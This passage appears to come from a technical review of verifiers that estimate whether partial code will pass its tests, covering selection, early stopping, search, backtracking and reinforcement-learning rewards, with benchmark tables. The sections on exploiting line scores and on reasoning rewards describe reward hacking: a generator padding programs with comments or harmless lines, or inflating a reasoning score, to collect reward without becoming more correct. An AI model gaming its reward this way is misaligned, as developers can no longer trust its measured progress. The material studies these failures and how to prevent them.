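| QwQ-32B | 84.8 / 89.6 / 86.0 | 70.9 / 76.2 / 79.6 | 36.1 / 41.9 / 41.9 | 54.3 / 54.2 / 53.1 |

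The mathematics verifier did better in eight of the twelve comparisons and the code verifier in two. On average, the mathematics verifier gained 4.7 points over a single attempt and the code verifier gained 3.8. Many of the differences between them are small, such as four problems out of 164 for the 32B generator on HumanEval+.

Code labels may still be useful despite this result. A language model labeled the steps used to train the code verifier, whereas the mathematics data included human labels and labels from sampled completions. Training on test results might have produced a stronger code verifier. Both verifiers also started from a large model that could already read code, and the comparison doesn't show how well that model chooses without verifier training, so some of the apparent transfer from mathematics may be ability the model already had.

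Chen and colleagues offer another explanation. They measured how similarly a model's weights respond to different answers, and found that the mathematics and code answers that verifiers chose were more alike than those they did not choose (30.95 against 26.75 on their scale). In one of their examples, an answer that reconsiders its own reasoning gets a higher score. A verifier could carry a preference for such answers over from mathematics to code without being able to find bugs. In the AdaptiveStep experiments, a verifier trained only on mathematics did only slightly worse at choosing answers than one trained on code, which fits either explanation.

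### Stopping weak attempts early

Groeneveld and colleagues suggested using their verifiers for early stopping but did not test it. We can roughly calculate how much it would save from the verifiers' error rates.

Suppose a share p of attempts pass, and a rule checks each attempt after a fraction t of its tokens. The rule stops a share f of the failing attempts and, by mistake, a share g of the passing ones. In total it stops s = (1 − p)f + pg. Compared with never stopping, the number of tokens spent per passing program is

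(1 − (1 − t)s) / (1 − g).

The numerator is the average fraction of an attempt that the generator writes, and the denominator is the share of passing attempts that the rule does not stop. The rule saves tokens only if (1 − t)s is greater than g.

The strict rule in the next table stops 74.8% of failing attempts and 27.5% of passing ones. These rates come from the 14B verifier with balanced training, tested on complete programs in the unbalanced test data. The cautious rule is hypothetical and stops 40% of failing attempts and 5% of passing ones. Values below 1 are savings.

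| Check after | Strict, p = 0.45 | Cautious, p = 0.45 | Strict, p = 0.10 | Cautious, p = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of tokens | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 50% of tokens | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 75% of tokens | 1.19 | 0.99 | 1.14 | 0.96 |

At Phi-4-mini's average pass rate of 45%, applying the strict rule at the halfway point saves no tokens overall, because replacing the passing programs it discards takes as many tokens as it saves by stopping failing ones early. This calculation assumes that the verifier is as accurate at the halfway point as it is on complete programs, but its real accuracy there is close to guessing. Stopping half of all attempts at random after a quarter of their tokens would raise the number of tokens used per passing program by 25%.

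Early stopping looks better on hard problems, where there are few correct attempts to stop by mistake, but Groeneveld and colleagues' training data leave out the hardest problems. The formula ignores any difference in length between failing and passing attempts, so early stopping would save more computation if failing attempts ran longer. It would save less once the verifier's own computation is included.

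A fixed threshold also works only if a given score means the same thing on every problem, which balanced training prevents. An alternative is to run several attempts at a problem in parallel and drop the lowest-scoring ones. This only requires the scores to rank those attempts correctly, and it extends naturally to search.

### Search in large blocks

Value-Guided Search, which Wang and colleagues developed for competition mathematics, is a form of beam search. With a budget of four, the generator writes four blocks of up to 4,096 tokens. The value model scores the four partial solutions, and the search keeps the best two. The generator then writes two continuations of each, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are finished. For large budgets, several searches run separately so that the solutions don't all share the same opening. The method then adds up the scores of the finished solutions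 that give each answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, this method solved 45.7% of the problems in four competitions, compared with 39.7% for an unweighted vote among independent solutions. (The budget is 64 solutions in the paper's summary but 256 in its table of results.) A weighted vote without search reached 43.2%, so more than half of the gain came from scoring finished solutions with the value model. The search added the other 2.5 points, or about three of the 120 problems. When two existing process reward models guided the search instead, it added only 0.4 points to the weighted vote.

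The method also raised the scores of larger generators, from 50.5% to 56.4% for a 7B generator and from 59.6% to 61.0% for a 14B generator. On one of the four competitions, however, the 14B generator's score fell from 67.0% to 59.6%. The value model had learned to estimate the 1.5B generator's chances of success, which may be a poor guide to what a stronger model can finish.

Two parts of this recipe do not carry over easily to code. Voting works on mathematical answers because many solutions end in the same number, but two correct programs rarely have the same text, so one would have to run the programs on some inputs and group them by their outputs. The blocks are also longer than a whole attempt by Phi-4-mini, so searching with them would amount to choosing among finished programs. Such a search makes more sense for models that reason for thousands of tokens before they write code.

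More elaborate search takes more time. In their mathematics experiments, Chen and colleagues found that Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps returning to branches that look promising or that it has rarely tried, did best for a given number of samples. When they limited running time instead, simple best-of-N was ahead at first.

### Erasing tokens

A search can also discard a few tokens instead of a whole attempt. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, show why this could save so many tokens. Suppose a generator writes random zeros and ones, and only a string of 20 zeros counts as a success. Writing whole strings until one succeeds takes about 21 million tokens on average, but a perfect verifier that rejects each wrong digit immediately reduces the average to 40. This verifier has an easier task than forecasting, because it only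 has to determine whether any successful continuation exists.

Their practical method allows for an imperfect verifier. After each token, the verifier scores the prefix. If the score is too low, the method erases the last four tokens, replaces them with the generator's most likely choices, and resumes normal sampling. It can do this up to four times per attempt. The most likely tokens lead back to familiar text, where the generator makes fewer mistakes.

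In the code experiment, CodeLlama-7B wrote test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. Each prompt gave the function a different name and asked for eight tests. The verifier was a linear probe on the generator's hidden state. The score was the number of distinct correct tests divided by the number requested.

| Method | Distinct correct tests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, best settings | 0.660 | 0.042 |
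| Best of two candidates for each line | 0.684 | 0.038 |
| Best of eight candidates for each line | 0.559 | 0.038 |
| Backtracking, random verifier | 0.663 | 0.027 |
| Backtracking, trained verifier | 0.714 | 0.011 |
| Backtracking, exact verifier | 0.719 | 0.022 |

Backtracking scored 0.054 higher than ordinary sampling, a lead only slightly larger than its standard error. The evidence is stronger under worse sampling settings. At a temperature of 1.2, with no filter on unlikely tokens, backtracking raised the score from 0.269 to 0.440. It may therefore work mainly by removing badly chosen tokens, which good sampling settings largely prevent.

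Erasing too readily lowered the score. Reducing the rejection threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, so that the method erased only when the verifier was confident of an error, improved the score from 0.676 to 0.714. Erasing ten tokens instead of four reduced the score to 0.622. The small gap between the trained and exact verifiers shows that this task is easy to judge, because a test case for appending to a list is short and its errors are local, whereas a wrong algorithm can look correct for much longer.

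### How small errors compound

Steering token by token is exact if the estimates are. Choose each next token t with probability

p(t | prefix) × v(prefix + t) / v(prefix).

These probabilities add up to 1 because of the averaging property. In the example with two plans, the sorting plan now has probability 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8, which is its share of the passing programs. Continuing this way to the last token produces only passing programs, in the same proportions as the generator would have written them.

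*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens when the estimates are slightly wrong. In its first example, a generator picks the letters a, b and c at random, and a string succeeds if it contains no c. The verifier's estimates are exact, except that they are, say, 10% too high for every prefix ending in a. The steered generator then writes a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This is hard to notice in a string of 100 letters, where the number of a's normally varies by about 5 in either direction. In a string of 10,000 letters, it adds about 238 a's where the normal variation is 50, so the output is very unlike a typical successful string. Every string still succeeds, but the strings are less varied. Steered programs could likewise all pass their tests while mostly using one kind of solution.

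In their second example, the quality of the output does suffer. The verifier gives exact values, but always one token late, so every candidate for the next token gets the same score and the generator has no guidance in choosing between them. Something similar would happen with code if a verifier detected a wrong comparison operator only after the rest of the line was written.

A score that arrives after a token is added can still show that the token was a mistake, which is a reason to allow erasing. VGB, a method from Rohatgi and colleagues, randomly adds or erases tokens. At any prefix, the weight for adding a token t is p(t | prefix) times the estimate for the longer text, and the weight for erasing the last token is the estimate for the current text. If the estimate for one prefix is double the true value, VGB enters that prefix too often but is also more likely to erase its last token,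 and the two effects cancel. If the real tests score the finished programs, and the estimates stay within a constant factor of the true values, VGB eventually produces passing programs in the right proportions, however long they are.

This guarantee requires many extra moves. With exact estimates, the weights for adding a token sum to v(prefix), which is also the weight for erasing one, so half of all moves go backwards. Reaching the end of a 300-token program would take about 300², or 90,000, moves on average. Adding or erasing tokens in blocks reduces this number.

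The condition on the estimates is also demanding. An estimate of 0.05 for a prefix with a true value of 0.0005 is off by less than 0.05, but it is 100 times too high. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient method can have a useful guarantee if the only limit is on the difference between the estimate and the true value. Researchers usually report verifier errors as differences of this kind.

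For code, Rohatgi and colleagues used the same list-appending task with a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters. They compared VGB with token-by-token steering that never erases an accepted token. Both methods used the true result at the end, and the comparison counted only valid test cases, so it measured variety instead of accuracy. VGB matched the lengths of naturally occurring valid tests better, with an error of 70 (standard error 8) compared with 92 (standard error 7). The mix of data types and the share of distinct tests were about the same for both methods. VGB generally needed more computation, and the experiment does not show that it helps a generator solve more programming problems.

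### Compilers and tests during generation

For code, tools that don't need training can do part of the verifier's work. Compilers, type checkers and tests give definite answers, but each needs a certain amount of finished code.

| Check | Earliest point | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned estimate | Any token, even in a plan | Signs of failure learned from earlier attempts | Unfamiliar errors; it gives only a probability |
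| Compiler or type checker | The end of a statement | Violations of the language's rules | Valid code that does the wrong thing |
| Tests | The end of a function | Wrong results on the tested inputs | Wrong results on other inputs |

*Verifiers in the Loop* (Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) runs compilers and type checkers while a model translates programs from C to Rust and from JavaScript to TypeScript. At the end of each statement, block or function, its software converts the unfinished program into a form the compiler or type checker can process, then runs the check. If the check fails, the software deletes the last statement and passes the error message to the model. If the same error persists, it deletes the enclosing block or function.

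With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of translations that passed the compiler's checks rose from 72.3% to 82.0% for Rust and from 33.3% to 46.0% for TypeScript. The baseline had the same token limit and could also use error messages, but only after writing a whole program. Recovering from errors during generation mattered most. On 100 Rust cases, the full method had a pass rate of 85%, compared with 74% without error messages and 70% when the software stopped at the first error and started over.

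The Rust results show that compiling is weak evidence that a program is correct, since about nine in ten of the programs that compiled were still wrong. Only 8.3% of the translations behaved like the original C program in every test, compared with 9.3% for the baseline, a difference that could easily be chance.

A compiler may be late to report even the errors it can detect. Rust allows only one owner for some kinds of data. In one example, a statement passes ownership of a message to another function, and a later statement tries to print the message. The compiler accepts the first statement and reports an error at the second, although the first is the one that needs repair. A partial program that compiles may therefore still need changes to the code already written. Zhou and colleagues found that their method fixed 50% of failed Rust translations when the repair lay on the lines the compiler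 had flagged, and 30% when it lay entirely elsewhere, though these groups had only 12 and 27 cases.

Tests can also stop an attempt because it has already succeeded. Models often follow a correct function with explanations, examples or repetitive text. In *Babbling Suppression*, Solovyeva and Castor (2026) check the output for complete functions during generation, run the tests on each well-formed one, and stop generating as soon as one passes them all. In Python, CodeLlama-7B often continued to the 1,000-token limit even though its correct solution had ended within the first 200 tokens.

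Average energy use fell in 29 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, and by at least 20% in 22. The largest reductions were 65% for Python and 62% for Java. Running the checks raised the energy per token by up to 24%, so models that rarely kept generating after a working solution had little to gain. The method didn't lower accuracy, because it stops generation only after a function has passed the tests that determine success. It therefore can't shorten an attempt that never passes. Stopping such an attempt before there is a function to test would require a forecast of whether it will pass.

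### When a verifier is worth calling

Coding agents work in steps, such as opening files, editing code, running commands and reading the results. Poor steps waste computation because the agent reprocesses the growing history at each later step. But sampling and comparing alternatives at every step also takes a lot of computation.

*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) uses a 4-billion-parameter verifier model to decide when an agent should compare alternative actions. The agent proposes one action and carries it out if the verifier's score for it is above a threshold. Otherwise the agent proposes alternatives, the verifier scores them all, and the agent carries out the highest-scoring action.

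The verifier's score estimates how much an action advances the task, not the probability that the attempt will succeed. To build the training data, Zou and colleagues took successful attempts by two strong commercial models and had weaker and stronger models propose different actions at each step. They ran each action to see its immediate result, and GPT-5.6 then judged how much the action advanced the task. The verifier learns to make these judgments before the action runs, which requires it to predict the result. This method can label a single step without sampling completions to the end, but the labels depend on GPT-5.6's judgment.

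The tests ran MiniMax-M2.7 as the agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Costs are relative to the agent working alone.

| Method | Solved (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 75.5 | 1.00 |
| Choose one of three complete attempts | 75.9 | 3.50 |
| Compare actions at every step, agent as verifier | 75.3 | 3.35 |
| Compare actions at every step, untrained 4B verifier | 76.4 | 2.26 |
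| Compare only after a low score, untrained 4B verifier | 76.9 | 1.20 |
| Compare only after a low score, trained 4B verifier | 77.2 | 1.09 |

The trained verifier triggered a comparison at 3.4% of steps. It was also tested with a second agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The share of problems solved rose from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost, even though the training data included none of that agent's actions.

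The savings compared with checking every step are clear, but the improvement over the agent alone, about nine problems out of 500, is less certain. The reported uncertainty for the agent alone is 1.4 percentage points, or seven problems. Zou and colleagues also chose the threshold for MiniMax-M2.7 using 202 of the same 500 problems. They did not tune it separately for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so that result is the fairer test. The reported costs exclude the cost of running the small verifier.

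Choosing among complete attempts did surprisingly badly here. A perfect choice among three attempts would have solved 82.2% of the tasks, but MiniMax-M2.7, judging its own attempts, gained less than half a percentage point over a single attempt. A finished attempt is easier to judge than an unfinished one only if the verifier can tell whether a change to a large project works or merely looks plausible.

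In a preliminary study, Zou and colleagues tried a simpler rule: compare alternatives only at the steps where the agent was wrapping up its work. This solved 76.6% of the problems while checking 4% of the steps, compared with 76.0% when checking every step. Checking at regular intervals did not give the same benefit. The simple rule cost 1.29 times as much as the agent alone because the large model did the scoring, but it identified useful steps to check about as well as the trained verifier did.

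## Using the estimates as rewards in training

Success estimates can also help train the generator, which choosing, stopping and steering leave unchanged. In reinforcement learning from test results, the generator writes several programs for a problem and the tests score them. An update then makes the tokens of better programs more likely and those of worse programs less likely. The size of each change depends on the token's advantage, which is how much better the result was than expected.

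### Problems on which every attempt fails

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used training method, takes the expected result from a group of attempts at the same problem:

advantage = reward − average reward in the group.

The standard version also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure 0. If one of ten attempts passes, its advantage is 0.9 before this division, and each failing attempt has an advantage of −0.1. If all ten fail or all ten pass, every advantage is 0 and the generator learns nothing from the problem.

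All the attempts at a problem often receive the same reward. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, ten independent attempts will all fail about 60% of the time. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with a group of ten attempts per problem, and typically 60% to 70% of the groups had identical rewards.

Early work varied the reward by type of failure. *B-Coder* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) used a reward of 1 for passing all tests, −0.3 for failing a test, −0.6 for a program that doesn't run and −1 for one that doesn't compile. This distinguishes a crash from a wrong answer, but among programs that run but fail a test, a nearly correct algorithm gets the same reward as a completely wrong one.

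An estimate for partial programs could identify which of ten failing attempts had the best opening. Suppose a generator solves a problem 2% of the time, and all its successes start with the same opening. It chooses that opening 10% of the time and succeeds from it 20% of the time. In a group of ten attempts, all ten fail 82% of the time, but at least one uses that opening 65% of the time. If the generator has no chance of solving the problem, its chance is also 0 from every prefix it can reach, so even perfect estimates would give no signal.

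### Line scores as reward and as critic

Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) used scores for single lines as rewards in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*. To label a program, they cut it at the middle line and have the generator write up to 20 completions. If any completion passes all tests, the opening counts as correct and the search continues in the later lines. Otherwise it continues in the earlier ones. The search ends at the first line after which no completion passes. Lines before it get the label +1, and that line and all later ones get −1. A 30-line program needs at most five cuts, and so at most 100 completions instead of the 600 needed to test every line.

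These are hard labels, and one passing completion out of 20 is enough for +1, so even an opening with a 20% probability of success gets +1 about 99% of the time. If the probability is 5%, all 20 completions fail 36% of the time, and the search then labels every later line −1 without testing any of them.

The verifier was trained on programs from four stages of an earlier training run, so its training data covered how the generator's code changes during training. *ExecuCritic* (2026) keeps training its verifier on the generator's current programs, but that verifier scores only finished programs.

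Dai and colleagues used the line scores in two ways. First, they gave the generator extra reward at the end of each line, equal to the verifier's score times a small weight, in addition to the test result at the end of the program. The second use relates to their training method, PPO (proximal policy optimization), which uses a critic instead of a group average. The critic predicts from each prefix how much reward is still to come, and in the simplest case the advantage is the reward minus this prediction. They started the critic as a copy of the verifier, so it already had some information about which prefixes were promising.

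The two generators were Qwen2.5-7B and Doubao-Lite, an in-house ByteDance model of similar size. Both were trained on a data set that included about 30,000 programming problems. The table shows their pass@1.

| Generator | Line scores used as | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | not used | 73.8 | 62.4 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | initial critic | 75.4 | 63.1 | 29.6 |
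| Qwen2.5-7B | extra reward | 76.0 | 63.4 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | both | 74.3 | 65.4 | 30.1 |
| Doubao-Lite | not used | 65.1 | 61.9 | 28.2 |
| Doubao-Lite | initial critic | 69.8 | 63.3 | 28.2 |
| Doubao-Lite | extra reward | 70.0 | 62.1 | 28.9 |
| Doubao-Lite | both | 70.9 | 63.8 | 29.8 |

Using the scores in both ways improved all six results, by 0.5 to 5.8 points, and gave the best result in five of them. Neither use alone is clearly better than the other. The table gives one figure per setting and doesn't show how much results vary between repeated training runs, so the smaller differences could be chance.

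Hard problems motivated the method, but they did not account for its gains. On the hard LiveCodeBench problems, using both changed the pass rate from 1.4% to 1.7% for Qwen and from 1.7% to 1.6% for Doubao-Lite. The training problems provide better evidence of wider exploration, since the share that Doubao-Lite solved at least once in 30 attempts rose by nearly 4%. The method helped mainly with responses longer than 100 tokens.

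The verifier's training data mattered as much as the method. Doubao-Lite reached its 29.8% on LiveCodeBench when the verifier was trained only on failed programs with an opening that the generator could still complete correctly. With three other selections, including all the data, it scored 26.9% to 27.8%, less than the 28.2% it reached without line scores. Dai and colleagues compared the selections on LiveCodeBench itself, so the 29.8% is probably somewhat too high.

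### Labels from altered reference solutions

*Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRLCoder, which labels code segments by editing a correct reference solution instead of sampling completions. A teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, changes one line or block at a time. Some changes are meant to alter what the code does and others to preserve it. PRLCoder then runs the tests with the rest of the reference solution unchanged, and labels the edited segment "chosen" if the program passes and "rejected" if it doesn't. It labels every segment of the original solution "chosen".

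Such a label depends on one particular continuation. Suppose the teacher rewrites a line so that it stores its result under a new variable name. The line is as good as before, but the rest of the reference solution uses the old name, so the program crashes and the line is labeled rejected. A generator writing its own continuation could have used the new name. The rejected examples are also damaged copies of correct programs, and Ribeiro and colleagues found that telling a program from a damaged copy of it is a different task from judging independent attempts.

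Ye and colleagues trained a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model in two ways on APPS+, a cleaned-up version of APPS. In the first, they trained a small reward model on the line labels and used it to supply rewards for PPO. In the second, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model and instead raises the probability of a chosen segment relative to a rejected one.

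| Training | APPS+ (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| Reward model for whole programs | 30.8 | 19.6 |
| RLTF, rewards from test feedback | 32.4 | 21.4 |
| StepCoder, rewards from test feedback | 36.1 | not reported |
| PRLCoder, line reward model with PPO | 35.2 | 22.6 |
| PRLCoder, line pairs with DPO | 36.7 | not reported |
| PRLCoder, block pairs with DPO | 38.8 | 24.2 |

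PRLCoder's headline lead of 2.7 points over the best outcome-trained method comes from the version without a reward model. With a reward model, PRLCoder did slightly worse than StepCoder, which addresses the lack of successes by training first on nearly finished programs. The reward model was right about 75% of the time during training, and Ye and colleagues suspect that its errors made PPO less effective. The DPO results may also be partly due to the teacher, because the generator learns to imitate code that a much stronger model wrote or rewrote. A DPO run on whole programs would have separated the effect of the line labels from that of DPO.

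### How a generator can exploit line scores

Reinforcement learning favors whatever gets the most reward, including behavior the designers didn't intend. Suppose a verifier gives every line a score of 0.5, and training adds these scores to a reward of 1 for passing the tests. A ten-line program that passes gets 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6, while a forty-line program that fails gets 40 × 0.5 = 20, so the generator learns to write long programs.

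Dai and colleagues took three precautions:

- They divided each line's score by the number of lines. In the example, the passing program then earns 1.5 and the failing one 0.5.
- They gave comments a label of 0, because a generator could otherwise collect positive scores with comments, which are easier to write than correct code.
- They gave the line scores a weight of 0.25 for programs that fail and 0.025 for programs that pass, so that a generator with a working solution has little to gain from pleasing the verifier.

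Ye and colleagues dealt with comments more simply, by telling the generator not to write any.

Even if the total score is divided by the program's length, a model can still raise its reward by padding. A failing program with two lines scored +1 followed by eight scored −1 averages −0.6. Adding ten comments, each scored 0, raises the average to −0.3 if they count as lines. Adding ten harmless lines of code before the error instead, each scored +1, raises it to +0.2, though neither change brings the program closer to passing.

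### Rewarding the change in the estimate

A cleaner solution is to reward each step for how much it changes the estimate. Let f₀ be the estimated success probability at the prompt and f₁, f₂, …, fₙ the estimates after each of n steps. Step t earns fₜ − fₜ₋₁. In the total, all the intermediate estimates cancel:

(f₁ − f₀) + (f₂ − f₁) + … + (fₙ − fₙ₋₁) = fₙ − f₀.

A line that leaves the estimate unchanged gets zero reward, so padding the program with such lines doesn't increase the total. The initial estimate f₀ depends only on the problem, so the generator can't influence it. If the actual test result replaces the last estimate, a passing program's total reward is exactly 1 higher than a failing program's on the same problem, regardless of errors in the verifier's earlier estimates. If the verifier's score for the finished program is kept instead, the generator can still increase its reward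 by writing incorrect programs that the verifier scores highly.

In the earlier example with two plans, the estimate rises from 0.5 at the prompt to 0.8 after the plan to sort the list first, so the plan receives a reward of 0.3. If the code then passes, the code receives another 0.2, for a total of 0.5. If the code fails because of a bad loop bound, it receives −0.8, for a total of −0.5. Step-by-step credit is attractive because the plan keeps its 0.3 even when the program fails. With GRPO, every step in the failed attempt would get the same negative advantage.

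This separation depends on how training uses the rewards. If a token's advantage sums all the rewards from that token on, the changes again cancel, leaving the test result minus the estimate just before the token. PPO with an ordinary critic computes the same advantage in the simplest case, and the sorting plan again gets −0.5 when its program fails. To give the plan its own 0.3, training must count only the change that the plan causes.

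When the advantage is the test result minus the estimate, an error in the estimate adds noise but doesn't change the average update, because the estimate doesn't depend on the next token. But an error can push the generator in the wrong direction every time if the advantage is only the change in the estimate.

### The accuracy of learned critics

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) compared the estimates of PPO's critics with success rates from sampled completions on mathematics problems. The estimates were often far off, and the critics barely beat random choice at ranking alternative next steps.

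VinePPO drops PPO's critic. It samples completions before and after each reasoning step and uses the difference between the two success rates as the advantage of every token in the step. With generators of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, it outperformed PPO and GRPO. Each update took longer, but training needed fewer updates and surpassed the other methods' best results in as little as a third of the time.

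The sampled differences are noisy. With eight completions at each point, a difference can have an error of 0.25, and Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps hardly change the success probability. But this noise averages out over many updates, unlike a critic's systematic errors.

The TPPO study supports this criticism, as the standard critics it tested tracked rises and falls in the success probability no better than chance. Its own critic tracked them only slightly better, yet it raised average mathematics scores by a surprisingly large 7.0 and 8.4 points for two Qwen models. Wang and colleagues also report gains on coding tasks.

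Another approach is to give the critic information that the generator doesn't have. In *Privy to the Foil* (2026), a standard critic's error generally grew as an attempt got longer. At the end of the attempt, it ranked a successful attempt above an unsuccessful one in 78% of pairs, compared with about 94% for a critic with extra information. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model's critic that can be given test results, later steps and even the final pass or fail during training. Greater accuracy doesn't always help, because a critic that copied the final result would be perfectly accurate, but every advantage would be 0 and the generator would learn nothing.

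The available comparisons for code evaluate the trained generators but don't measure how accurate the critics were on partial programs. In *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 45.4% on four code benchmarks after PPO and 45.8% after GRPO, which has no critic. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) replaces the critic with a small predictor that takes the generator's hidden states as input. On code, one generator scored 71.8% with this method and 73.1% with PPO, while another scored 64.0% with this method and 62.5% with PPO. A full-sized critic therefore had no clear advantage in these comparisons. The VinePPO test would apply directly to programs.

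### Partial credit from individual tests

Rewarding a program for the share of tests it passes gives partial credit to programs that fail overall. This requires no learned model, but it can make training worse because most tests are easy. On 53% of the problems in TACO, a collection of programming exercises, the Qwen model that Wang, Liu and colleagues trained already passed over 90% of the tests in more than 80% of its attempts.

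Suppose the reward is the fraction of tests passed, and a problem has 18 easy tests and 2 hard ones. A program that passes only the easy tests gets 0.9. Another program uses the idea needed to pass both hard tests but fails four easy ones, so it gets 0.8 and training would favour the first program.

VeRPO, the method in *Beyond Binary*, divides each test's weight by roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate, so the 18 easy tests together count about as much as a single test. It also gives less weight to tests that most attempts pass. It combines this partial credit with the usual reward for passing every test. The table shows results when the generator had up to four tries at each problem and received test feedback after each try.

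| Reward | BigCodeBench (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | Codeforces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail only | 60.9 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Share of tests passed only | 59.5 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| Share of tests passed, plus pass or fail | 61.2 | 32.0 | 35.8 |
| Weighted tests only | 62.1 | 31.1 | 37.6 |
| Weighted tests, plus pass or fail | 62.5 | 33.1 | 40.4 |

Partial credit accounts for only part of the 8.8-point gain on Codeforces, a set of contest problems. Without it, the same system scored 34.7%, so about 3 points of the gain come from other changes, including a bonus for succeeding in fewer tries. With a single try per problem, the average gain over pass-or-fail rewards was 1.3 points.

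Partial credit also cut the share of groups without a signal to below 25% for most of training, and computing it took less than 0.02% of the training time. But partial credit is available only after the program is finished, and it doesn't show which line caused a failure. Wang and colleagues compared VeRPO with a learned reward model that scores whole programs. With a single try, training with the learned model gave results about 0.9 points worse on average than training with pass-or-fail rewards. With several tries, training with the learned model collapsed. They did not test a model that scores lines.

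### Rewards for reasoning and for predicted states

*ReCode* uses a learned reward model to score the reasoning written before the code. The training data came from a larger language model, which wrote reasoning for each problem, then an improved version and a deliberately flawed one. The reward model was trained on pairs of these versions to prefer the better one.

The generator receives the reasoning score only if its program passes all tests. Without that condition, the score rose to nearly its maximum within 50 training steps while the generator's performance stagnated. With the condition, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 58.5% across several code benchmarks, compared with 54.9% when trained on test results and output format alone and 50.4% before training.

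Counting the reasoning score only when the program passes its tests prevents the generator from earning reward for persuasive reasoning that leads to wrong programs, but it also means the score gives no signal when every attempt in a group fails. The score does add information when every attempt passes, because it can still distinguish between them. The reward model is only modestly accurate, picking the better reasoning in 62.6% of the pairs in ReCode's benchmark.

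Rewards for single steps are harder to exploit if a program can check the steps. *StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) inserts print statements into existing programs and trains a model to predict what each will print. The predictions are checked against the output of the Python interpreter. A correct prediction gets a larger reward if the predictions after it are also correct, which favours steps that lead to a correct account of the whole run.

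With the step rewards, the model predicted 80.7% of the intermediate values correctly on one benchmark, compared with 66.3% after training that rewarded only the final answer. The gains in writing programs were much smaller. Compared with the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, pass rates rose from 88.4% to 90.1% on HumanEval, from 83.5% to 85.0% on MBPP and from 18.2% to 19.4% on LiveCodeBench. The experiments that isolate the step rewards cover only the prediction of program behaviour, so these small gains may come from other parts of the training. The method also has to run a complete program, so it can't reward a model for writing a good partial program.

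### Simpler automatic checks

In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared five rewards that need no learned verifier: having the right output format, having valid syntax, passing a static checker, resembling a reference solution, and passing tests. They trained two left-to-right models and two diffusion models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on hard problems.

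For the two left-to-right models, using test results as the reward changed the pass rate on LiveCodeBench by less than one point, from 29.7% to 29.1% and from 33.4% to 33.6%. This would be expected if, in most groups of attempts at hard problems, every attempt fails. The static checker did about as well as the tests or better on three of the four models, and running the tests roughly doubled the training time of the left-to-right models. A learned line score would have to improve on this quicker check as well as on test results.

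Adding rewards together can also make a model worse. One of the diffusion models solved 65.2% of HumanEval before training and 57.3% after training on the sum of the format, syntax, static-check and test rewards. When Ouyang and colleagues introduced the same four rewards one after another, moving on only when the model did well enough on the current one, it solved 64.6%.
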